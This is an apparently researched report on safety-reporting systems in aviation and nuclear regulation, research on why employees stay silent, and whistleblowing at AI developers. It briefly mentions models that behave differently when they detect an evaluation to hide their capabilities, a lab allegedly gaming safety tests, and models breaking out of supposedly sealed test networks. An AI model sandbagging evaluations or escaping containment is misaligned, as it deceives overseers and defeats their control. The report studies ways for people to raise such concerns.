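2. NASA staff screen the report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the federal accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. An analyst reads the other reports and can use the strip to call the sender with questions. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots, according to NASA.
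4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report.
5. If a hazard seems to need correction, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act, which then decides what to do.
6. Selected reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

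After NASA returns the identification strip, it can no longer ask the sender questions. If a hotline gives anonymous reporters a PIN, its staff can keep asking them questions for months, but the hotline must protect the link to each reporter for as long as it exists.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA says ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. The alert rate is a poor measure of how useful the reports are, because one alert can draw on several reports and a report that prompts no alert may still help a researcher years later.

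The reports documented hazards such as distraction in the cockpit. Crews missed an altitude or a radio call while they did paperwork or chatted. These distractions broke no specific rule until 1981, when the FAA banned non-essential tasks and conversation during take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. By NASA's account, ASRS contributed considerably to this "sterile cockpit" rule. Investigators had already linked a 1974 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, to idle talk during the approach, but the ASRS reports came from flights that had landed safely, which accident investigators would never have examined.

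### Immunity for honest mistakes

People who report their own mistakes get something in return. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, if it learns of the violation from another source, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years
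- they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the reporters' proof of the date they filed. The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. In 2021 it said nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

This bargain probably affects what people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a personal reason to file within 10 days, whereas a mechanic who notices a badly worded manual gains no protection by reporting it. Pilots sent 69% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics sent 3%. Immunity may explain part of that gap, but so may differences in how many people hold each job and which other reporting programs they can use.

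### Why the reports give no accident rates

As with hotlines, nobody knows what share of incidents people report, so the number of reports cannot show how many incidents occurred. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a separate reporting program for operators of small jets and other charter aircraft. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell by 30%, from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests milder weather, lighter traffic and better safety as reasons, but acknowledges that fewer people may have taken part.

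ASRS has further limitations for estimating how often events occur. It sends accident reports elsewhere, two crew members may report the same event, and NASA does not verify their accounts. A cluster of reports about one runway can show that pilots find it confusing, but not that it is more dangerous than a runway nobody has reported.

### Allegations from nuclear workers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does investigate individual reports. Workers at nuclear plants can bring it allegations, which it defines as unproven claims of "impropriety or inadequacy" in anything it regulates. Because the definition includes inadequacy, a worker can report a weak procedure even if nobody has broken it. In practice, many allegations are about people's conduct. NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations, with retaliation and deliberate violations among the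 leading subjects. The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed that year, at the bottom of a five-year range of 18% to 26%.

The NRC also uses allegations to choose the sites where it checks whether workers are afraid to speak up. The median reactor site had three allegations from on-site sources in 2024, and a site with two reactors qualified for closer review if it had more than nine. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11.

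Inspectors reached opposite conclusions about Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, two plants the NRC could not have told apart by counting allegations. At Saint Lucie, they interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. At Quad Cities, they held interviews and focus groups with 179 people and judged that workers felt free to speak up.

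Saint Lucie's count then fell to two in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*. By itself, the fall could just as well mean that workers had given up raising concerns, but a follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems with the plant's safety culture.

### Formal objections by the regulator's own staff

An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who thinks the agency is wrong about a reactor usually has no misconduct to report. The agency therefore has two formal procedures for professional disagreement. Staff can refuse to concur with a draft, or file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, although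 the agency makes thousands of decisions.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A draft still under review | An established position |
| Time before the 2026 changes | 59 business days | Target of 135 business days, sometimes missed |
| Target since March 2026 | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |

Under an NRC directive (2023), when someone files a differing opinion, a panel with knowledge of the subject reviews it and reports to the head of the relevant office or region, or to a deputy. That official then decides. The objector must receive progress updates, the decision and the reasons for it, and can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can object too, and the NRC can add money to their contracts to pay for the time they spend writing the objection.

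The objector can nominate only one of the panel's three or more members, according to *NRC's Decision Making*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. In the case it describes, the director of the office that oversees reactors had authority over the final decision. An objector may therefore have to persuade the person whose office took the disputed position.

The NRC's figures do not show how often objections change a decision. The NRC (2014) reported that staff filed 28 differing opinions between 2004 and 2014 and that the agency decided 24 of them. It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the final decision, which could mean a reversal or just a better explanation. The survey missed anyone who had left, including any who left because of how the agency treated them. *Differing Views Program Improvement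 Project* (Harrison, 2018) used the NRC's tracking data to check staff complaints about the procedures, but the data covered only how long cases took.

Even a successful objection may not lead to a remedy. In April 2018 a panel agreed with an objector that NRC inspectors had wrongly penalised the owner of the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* found no sign by August that the regional office had corrected or explained its errors. The objector thought the regulator had been too strict, so dissent procedures do not always favour caution.

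The evidence on retaliation is mixed. Eight of the nine objectors in the 2014 survey said the NRC had treated them fairly. But Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes another survey, of staff who had refused to concur with drafts. Of those who answered, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. The NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. Samples this small can mislead in either direction. Everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, concedes that only one person may have answered.

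Objectors and managers want different improvements. Harrison found that objectors mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about the staff time involved. Former NRC officials made both complaints at a workshop described in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025). One recalled significant concerns that might have gone unaddressed without differing opinions, but participants also said cases could take years.

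Lutz and Cole recommend a simple safeguard, already part of the non-concurrence procedure, in which a manager summarises the objection and the objector checks and signs the summary. A signed summary would have given the FBI lawyers in the Moussaoui case the agent's own view.

The March 2026 changes mainly address the managers' complaint. Reviewers now work on an objection full time, check whether the agency has already settled the issue, and use a screening tool to rank its importance for safety. Nuclear News reports that two trials, both of non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 business days. This is good evidence that the process is fast, but not that its decisions are sound. The ranking is also risky when an objector argues that the agency has underestimated a danger, because reviewers may repeat the underestimate when deciding how much attention the objection deserves.

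### Boeing's reporting channels

Boeing had many channels for reporting safety concerns, but an expert panel found that employees were confused about which to use and when. Some also doubted that the channels would protect them from retaliation. Congress had told the FAA to convene the panel to review Boeing's safety culture after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It also found that senior managers saw the company's safety culture differently from the people below them.

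The panel paid particular attention to Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder, but the panel concluded that retaliation was still possible, notably through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel had blown off the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. In May 2024 Boeing gave the FAA a safety and quality plan, and said that reports to its Speak Up channel had risen by 500% early that year. The accident and its publicity could have produced such a rise without any gain in trust. In May 2025 the FAA granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's authority to carry out checks on the agency's behalf. That September the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, the FAA said, a Boeing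 employee with this delegated authority found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and a colleague pressed the employee to approve it anyway so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

### Applying these systems to AI developers

A shared system like ASRS would be most useful to AI developers for reporting faults in methods that several of them use. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. If someone at another company had reported that a supposedly sealed test network was connected to the internet, an alert without names could have prompted that search earlier. The alert would not have needed to describe how any model works.

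Concerns about a particular model are harder to share anonymously. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so deleting the name and flight number from a report usually hides who sent it. If only four people ran a test on an unreleased model, a report about that test points to those four even without a name. The NRC has the same problem with hospitals and other small users of radioactive material, and leaves them out of its published statistics partly because employers could work out who had complained.

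Commercial secrecy removes still more information. The NRC published one non-concurrence, about a request from the reactor company GE Hitachi, with blanks where the objectors named the interpretation they were defending. Readers can see that staff disagreed but cannot judge who was right. An AI developer could publish its staff's objections with similar redactions, but its readers would have the same problem.

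An AI incident reporting system would also receive too few reports to rely on patterns. If it received 100 a year and issued alerts at the ASRS rate, it would send one about every three years. Its staff would have to investigate reports one at a time, as the NRC's panels do, but they would lack aviation's long-established standards for what counts as a dangerous deviation.

Immunity would also have to come from the developer itself, which would need to promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because it imposes the penalty, but an engineer who misconfigures a test network probably has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. The developer's promise would need to cover more than dismissal, as the Boeing panel's concern about pay and furlough rankings suggests.

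The NRC's procedures are the closer match for a dispute over whether to release a model. They give the objector a reviewer, written reasons and an appeal without requiring proof that anyone broke a rule. But 135 business days is 27 weeks, and by then a developer may have released the model and begun testing its successor. Harrison notes that under the rules in force in 2018, an NRC manager with a "compelling reason" could also sign a disputed document before the review was complete. A developer with the same exception could easily treat a competitor's launch as such a reason.

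Both kinds of system depend on staff trusting the recipient, and that trust can be fragile. President Trump has fired an NRC commissioner and required the White House to review the agency's draft rules, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*. Staff at an AI developer might hesitate to send a technical concern to a public body if they expected politicians to influence its judgment. NASA has had 50 years to earn pilots' confidence, but a new recipient for AI reports would have to ask for sensitive information before it had any record of protecting such information.

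## Theory and experiments on why people stay silent

People also keep concerns to themselves for reasons other than distrust of the recipient. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about problems they had not raised with their superiors. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise something they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable taking problems to superiors.

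The 85% counts every interviewee who had stayed silent at least once, even those who had raised many other problems, so it doesn't show what share of concerns go unreported. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university, and 30% of them worked in finance. Their reasons for staying silent are more informative than the 85% figure, and most interviewees gave more than one.

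| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to criticism | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
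| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

More people mentioned being labeled a troublemaker than being punished. Milliken and colleagues suggest that the label can do lasting damage even if no one decides to retaliate, because colleagues trust the person less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate less readily. The person's work then suffers, which seems to confirm the label. A law against dismissal does little to prevent this kind of harm, and an investigator would struggle to prove it.

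People most often stayed silent about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and faults in how the organisation worked (35%). An engineer at an AI developer who doubts a safety test may have to raise both. One interviewee, at a not-for-profit organisation, said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought their coworkers knew of the problem and were uncomfortable raising it too. Many of them had concluded, often from what happened to others, that nobody would report it, whereas in the bystander effect people assume that someone else already has. Announcing that no one has yet reported a problem might therefore prompt some witnesses to speak but convince others that silence is wise.

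People can also stay silent without feeling afraid. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to examine beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. Employees believed, for example, that they needed solid data or a solution before speaking, and that they should never go over the boss's head. Such beliefs held back even suggestions meant to help the company. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson found that speaking up sometimes seems risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A researcher who can't explain an odd test result could easily wait for better data, although a reporting channel would be most useful while the cause was still unknown.

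Promising not to retaliate may not help. The American Accounting Association described an experiment in which explicit assurances that whistleblowers would be safe discouraged reporting. This may be because listing forbidden punishments reminds people of what could happen to them.

### When losing a job costs less

Interviewees may not know which of their reasons mattered most. Changes in unemployment benefits allow a more direct test of one of them, because they alter the cost of being fired without altering the reporting channel. Suppose a worker earns $4,000 a month, sees a 20% chance that reporting a hazard will lead to dismissal, and would need six months to find another job. With benefits of $1,500 a month, the expected loss from reporting is

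0.2 × 6 × ($4,000 − $1,500) = $3,000

If benefits rise to $2,000, the expected loss falls to $2,400. Workers who were close to reporting may now do so.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees in the United States filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not all baseless. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. Complaints would also rise if states raised benefits just as their workplaces were becoming more dangerous, but that would not easily explain why the effect was concentrated in those firms.

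A cut in benefits seems to have the opposite effect. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) found that sexual harassment charges became more than 30% more selective after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance following the Great Recession. Workers appear to have held back their weaker cases. Suppose there are 100 true cases, half of them with good evidence. If 40 people with good evidence and 40 without it report, 50% of reports are well supported. If fear reduces these numbers to 36 and 12, the share rises to 75%, but 32 fewer people report. A rising substantiation rate can therefore indicate that staff have become more afraid.

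Silence can also make workplaces more dangerous. Secure Communities, a US program that used local arrest records to identify people for deportation, made some immigrants more reluctant to deal with the authorities. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) found that in participating counties, safety complaints fell and injuries rose at workplaces with Hispanic workers. Grittner and Johnson think employers put less effort into safety because workers were less likely to complain. Protecting workers from retaliation appears to make workplaces safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14% of the fall in US fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to states' adoption of a rule that bars employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation.

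Protection from dismissal does little for employees who doubt that anyone will act on a report. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) explains that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programs or unsure whether regulators will investigate their tips. It adds that regulators increasingly issue press releases to address these problems.

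The prospect of losing a job probably discourages reporting at an AI developer too, but the effect may differ in size. Unemployment benefits would replace little of a researcher's pay and none of their unvested shares. A researcher whose visa depends on the job could also lose the right to stay in the country.

### Why acting on every report can silence people

A company that investigates only when someone reports a problem exposes the reporter. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018) analyses this with a model of three parties. A principal, such as senior management, wants to stop misconduct by an agent, such as a project manager. A monitor, such as an engineer on the project, sees what the agent does and can report it to the principal. The agent cannot read the report but can see whether the principal intervenes, and threatens to punish the monitor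 if the principal does.

If management always intervenes after a report and never otherwise, the engineer can avoid punishment by staying silent. The project manager's threat then prevents reports and never has to be carried out. If management also intervenes at random, a silent engineer may be punished anyway. Silence therefore protects the engineer less, and a project manager who keeps the threat in place will often have to punish someone who said nothing.

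A hypothetical company with 100 projects, 10 of which have a reporter, shows how much cover random reviews provide:

| Projects reviewed | Average number of reviews | Reported projects reviewed | Chance that a reviewed project had a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported projects, no others | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 25% of reported projects, 5% of the others | 7 | 2.5 | 36% |
| All reported projects, 20% of the others | 28 | 10 | 36% |

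Under both the second and third policies, a reported project is five times as likely to be reviewed as an unreported one, so a review reveals equally little under either policy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend starting with a policy that gets people to complain, then increasing enforcement while keeping the information that each intervention reveals constant. In the example, the company would move from the second policy to the third.

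When a hazard could be severe, ignoring three quarters of reports is a poor way to protect the people who make them. The third policy avoids this but requires nearly three times as many reviews as the first. The random reviews must also look like those prompted by reports. If reviewers go straight to one test log whenever someone has complained about it, the project manager will know that there was a complaint.

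### Hiding true answers among false ones

Garbling applies the same idea to surveys by adding known random noise to the recorded answers. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a computer changes some "no" answers to "yes" but never changes a "yes". Anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can plausibly say that the computer changed it.

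Suppose 1,000 employees answer a question to which 5% would truthfully say "yes", and the computer flips 20% of the "no" answers. The records contain the 50 true "yes" answers and 190 flipped ones, so the recorded rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24

The chance that any particular recorded "yes" is true is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. Management still learns the rate for the whole group. If *y* is the true rate, *g* the share of "no" answers flipped and *R* the recorded rate, then *R* = *y* + (1 − *y*) × *g*, which rearranges to

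*y* = (*R* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Here that gives (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 5%.

An older technique, proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, relied on respondents to do the randomising. In one version, people privately roll a die to decide whether to answer the sensitive question or a harmless one. Respondents often ignore the instruction and give the safest answer, so the estimate comes out too low. Having a computer randomly flip answers avoids this problem, but respondents have to believe that it flips them as promised.

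### A test among Bangladeshi garment workers

The first field test of the computerised method took place at one of Bangladesh's largest clothing manufacturers. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether, in the past year, their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a direct question or a garbled one with a flip rate of 20%. They also varied whether interviewers first spent time building rapport and whether interviewers asked for the supervisor's name.

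VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an account by the researchers, gives these rates after removing the artificial "yes" answers:

| Behaviour by supervisor | Asked directly | With garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

In the 2023 version of the paper, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. These percentages differ slightly from those implied by the table because they come from regressions that account for the other changes to the survey.

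Rapport had no statistically significant effect. Leaving out the supervisor's name increased reports of physical harassment (though the increase was only marginally significant) and had no detectable effect on the other two types of report. Deniability therefore increased reporting more than either of these attempts to make workers feel safe answering, although all the workers had already received strong assurances of confidentiality.

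Random assignment makes this good evidence that the survey method changed the answers, but weaker evidence that the additional "yes" answers were true. The formula removes the "yes" answers that the computer added but not any that workers made up. The researchers assume workers made up none, though deniability could also make false accusations safer. Still, the direct question almost certainly missed a good deal of harassment. In an earlier community survey of garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment and only 1% said they had experienced it, though several people can witness one incident.

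### Why small groups are hard to measure

The computer's noise averages out in a large group but not in a small one. Each truthful "no" has a chance *g* of becoming a "yes", which adds *g*(1 − *g*) to the variance of the number recorded. With *n* people there are (1 − *y*)*n* such answers. The typical error in the estimated rate, measured as one standard deviation, is therefore

√((1 − *y*) × *g* × (1 − *g*) / *n*) / (1 − *g*)

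For a team of 20 in which one person truthfully says "yes", the standard error of the estimate is about 11 percentage points, more than twice the true rate of 5%. The estimate can also be negative. If the computer flipped none of the 19 "no" answers, the formula would give (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about −19%.

Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by fixing the number of possible flips in advance. In a team of 20, the computer would mark exactly four people at random and record "yes" for each of them whatever they said. If one person truthfully says "yes", the total is five unless that person is among the four. The remaining error is much smaller:

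| Size of group, with a true rate of 5% | Error with independent flips | Error with a fixed number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

Fixing the number of "yes" answers the computer can produce weakens the protection. A manager who sees five "yes" answers and knows that the computer produced at most four can be certain that someone on the team complained.

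Garbled answers also limit what management can do. VoxDev suggests that they could justify sending a supervisor to training or reviewing the supervisor's work more closely, but not firing the supervisor without further investigation. Managers at an AI developer could use a garbled survey to ask whether staff had seen a dangerous test result that nobody had passed on. They could not use it to learn which result, because a written description cannot be flipped like a "yes" or "no". The survey could still help estimate how many concerns the ordinary channels miss. If it implied that 50 of 1,000 employees had a concern and only 10 had reported one, about four in five of those with a concern would be staying silent.

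### Information escrows

An information escrow preserves the details that a garbled survey loses. It holds a report and releases it only when a set condition is met, usually when a second report about the same matter arrives. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in a 2012 law review article. Escrows are meant for people who would speak if they knew they were not alone but do not want to go first. Neither person can see the other's report, so two matching accounts are stronger evidence than two people repeating the same rumour.

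The nonprofit Callisto has offered such a service to survivors of sexual assault at American colleges. It matches reports that identify the same perpetrator. Psst.org, a nonprofit for technology workers, runs an encrypted "digital safe" for information about their employers. Workers can ask for help immediately or leave the information there in case a colleague raises a similar concern.

The Bangladeshi survey suggests how often an escrow would receive a second report. Among teams with at least one worker who reported threats, 17% had a second worker who did so. The share was 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. An escrow that needed two reports of the same kind from one team would therefore have missed most cases. However, the survey did not reach every worker on each team, so some of these victims may not have been the only one on their team. An escrow could also find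 more matches by comparing reports across years or types of harassment.

An escrow has to make people much more willing to report before it outperforms an ordinary channel. Suppose five people have noticed a problem and each would report it openly with a chance of 20%. At least one report then arrives 67% of the time. If each deposits a report with chance *d*, the chance of at least two deposits is

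1 − (1 − *d*)^5 − 5*d*(1 − *d*)^4

If each person's willingness is 20%, the chance is only 26%. Even if the escrow doubled willingness to 40%, the chance would be 66%, no better than the ordinary channel's. With two witnesses instead of five, willingness would have to triple to 60% for the escrow to match the ordinary channel's 36%. An escrow therefore suits problems that many people have seen but few would report alone.

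These figures assume that the service recognises every match. Harassment reports can be matched by a name, but a technical hazard may not have one. One engineer might report suspiciously low scores on a hacking test, while another on a closed project reports that a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Both could be describing the same attempt by the model to hide what it can do. Software that matches words would probably miss the connection. A person with the right expertise might see it, but would have to read the deposits before any match existed, which would reduce the secrecy that led people to make them.

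Matching can also change what people choose to report. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models several potential victims of one abuser. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim becomes more willing to report if they expect others to do so. Reports then depend partly on these expectations and, in the model, can become almost uninformative. One remedy is a smaller punishment. If two matching deposits automatically stopped an AI model's release, staff who already opposed the release might submit doubtful concerns in the hope of a match. They would have less reason to do so if a match only started an investigation.

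Waiting for a match also takes time. If two engineers notice a fault and each deposits a report at a random point over the next 12 months, the first report arrives after four months on average and the second after eight. The escrow therefore holds a true warning for an average of four months, during which the developer may release the model. If the second engineer never deposits a report, the warning stays sealed unless the first chooses to release it alone.

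## Surveys and documented cases from AI developers

Researchers know much less about staff silence at AI developers than in garment factories. The direct evidence comes from a few surveys and sets of interviews, and a few dozen public cases. The surveys and interviews suggest what worries staff and what stops them from speaking up, while the cases show what happened to particular people. None of this evidence reliably measures how often staff notice hazards or report them.

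### Surveys and interviews

The oldest of these sources is a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a private company. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee thought their lab took a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain a system with human-level abilities. A person with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance.

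Many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This motive differs from fear of punishment, and it gives some reason for hope about internal channels, because people who stay quiet in public to keep their influence may still be willing to report concerns inside the company. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers".

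The interviews are good evidence that such worries existed in 2024, but they can't reliably show how common the worries were. The 200 experts included people from outside the labs, and Gladstone did not name the employees or their companies, so nobody else could check what they said. Containment later failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the employee who worried about it may not have worked at either company.

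In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, published a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that, of those asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Unvested shares therefore seem to matter roughly as the research on unemployment benefits would predict.

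The 82% figure has three weaknesses as a measure of silence about safety at frontier developers. "AI workers" could cover staff at any company building products with AI. The question asked about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. And 72% of respondents said they would support a memorandum to pause the development of AI capabilities, which may mean the survey attracted people who were already worried.

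Even with a perfect sample, Movchan's figure would measure the share of people who have ever stayed silent, not the share of concerns that went unraised. The same is true of the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among people in ordinary jobs. If everyone had ten concerns and a 16% chance of keeping quiet about each, about 83% of people would have stayed silent at least once (1 − 0.84^10), even though people would have raised 84% of their concerns overall. The two surveys' figures are also too close for Movchan's to be evidence that AI workers are unusually silent.

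The whistleblower nonprofit AIWI has designed a more targeted survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers the concerns employees could raise, the barriers to raising them, the available channels and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. The core questions take five minutes and an optional set takes ten. AIWI has promised a report but lists no results on the survey's website.

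To keep impostors out of its anonymous survey, AIWI controls where it recruits, asks about details that only insiders would know and removes contradictory answers. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the questionnaire, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same site. The contradiction may only be careless wording, but a cautious researcher could reasonably abandon the survey because of it.

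These checks cannot correct for who volunteers. If 10% of staff have an unreported concern and are five times as likely as their colleagues to take part, they will make up 36% of respondents. AIWI's design should therefore be better at identifying the barriers staff face than at estimating how many staff face them.

### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI has also reviewed more than 70 cases of whistleblowing related to AI safety and published 22 of them, six from named people and 16 from anonymous ones. The named cases go well beyond frontier models:

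| Person | Company | Concern | What followed, by AIWI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Agreements that stopped former staff criticising the company | Public scrutiny of the agreements |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Risks of AI, in research that executives stopped her publishing | Google pushed her out and later set up a responsible AI unit |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China, built in secret | He resigned, and Google ended the project |
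| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexualised pictures | Some safety features changed, but the product stayed on sale |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Vehicle safety | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from products that the company knew about and concealed | Her testimony shaped EU and UK laws on online services |

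All six tried internal channels first. Poulson, for example, spent about a month seeking answers inside Google before he resigned. This agrees with what Transformer's journalist had observed, and is evidence against the idea that people who go public are usually avoiding their employer's procedures. But six is a small sample. Even if AIWI had picked them at random, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of this result if only 61% of people who go public had tried internal channels first.

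AIWI also found that some change at the company followed in every named case, but this does not show that speaking out nearly always works. AIWI chose the cases from a longer list, and people are more likely to remember and document a case that had consequences. It also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. The harm to the individuals is clearer. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI published its account.

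The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists. Several came from people who knew ordinary operations in detail. More than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who label data for training models, reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Insiders at OpenAI said that safety evaluations had shrunk from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions of models than the ones released. A company's executives might not have known what the annotation workers reported, but they would have been well aware of the testing practices.

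In February 2026, anonymous insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to look for leakers by comparing news reports with what particular employees could have seen. Such tools make it harder for staff who leak to the press to stay anonymous. They could also undermine a company's own anonymous reporting channel if staff suspect that the security team can search it.

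### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in how it would handle more powerful systems. He was worried about the company's priorities, not a particular fault in a model. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* quotes his view that people focused on safety were being "increasingly marginalized".

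When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. His refusal put about $2 million of vested equity at risk, 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. He described his decision on LessWrong, an online forum, and journalists then published the terms that OpenAI had been giving departing staff. In May 2024 the company said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. AIWI cites a LessWrong post claiming that the agreements had bound more than 500 people and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. Former employees did not have to announce their release, so the count of five does not show how many remained bound.

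That June, 13 current and former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory who still worked at a developer. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously.

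In Congress, Warren and Trahan soon cited the insiders' warnings in a letter of their own to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Schatz's office published another letter, asking whether OpenAI protected its own staff from retaliation and gave them whistleblower channels, as its code of conduct required of suppliers.

### Earlier disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, wrote an internal memo in 2023 criticising how OpenAI protected its secrets, and later sent it to board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason and also accused him of leaking a document. He said he had shown that document to three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the story was damning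 if true and complete, but warned that it came from only one side.

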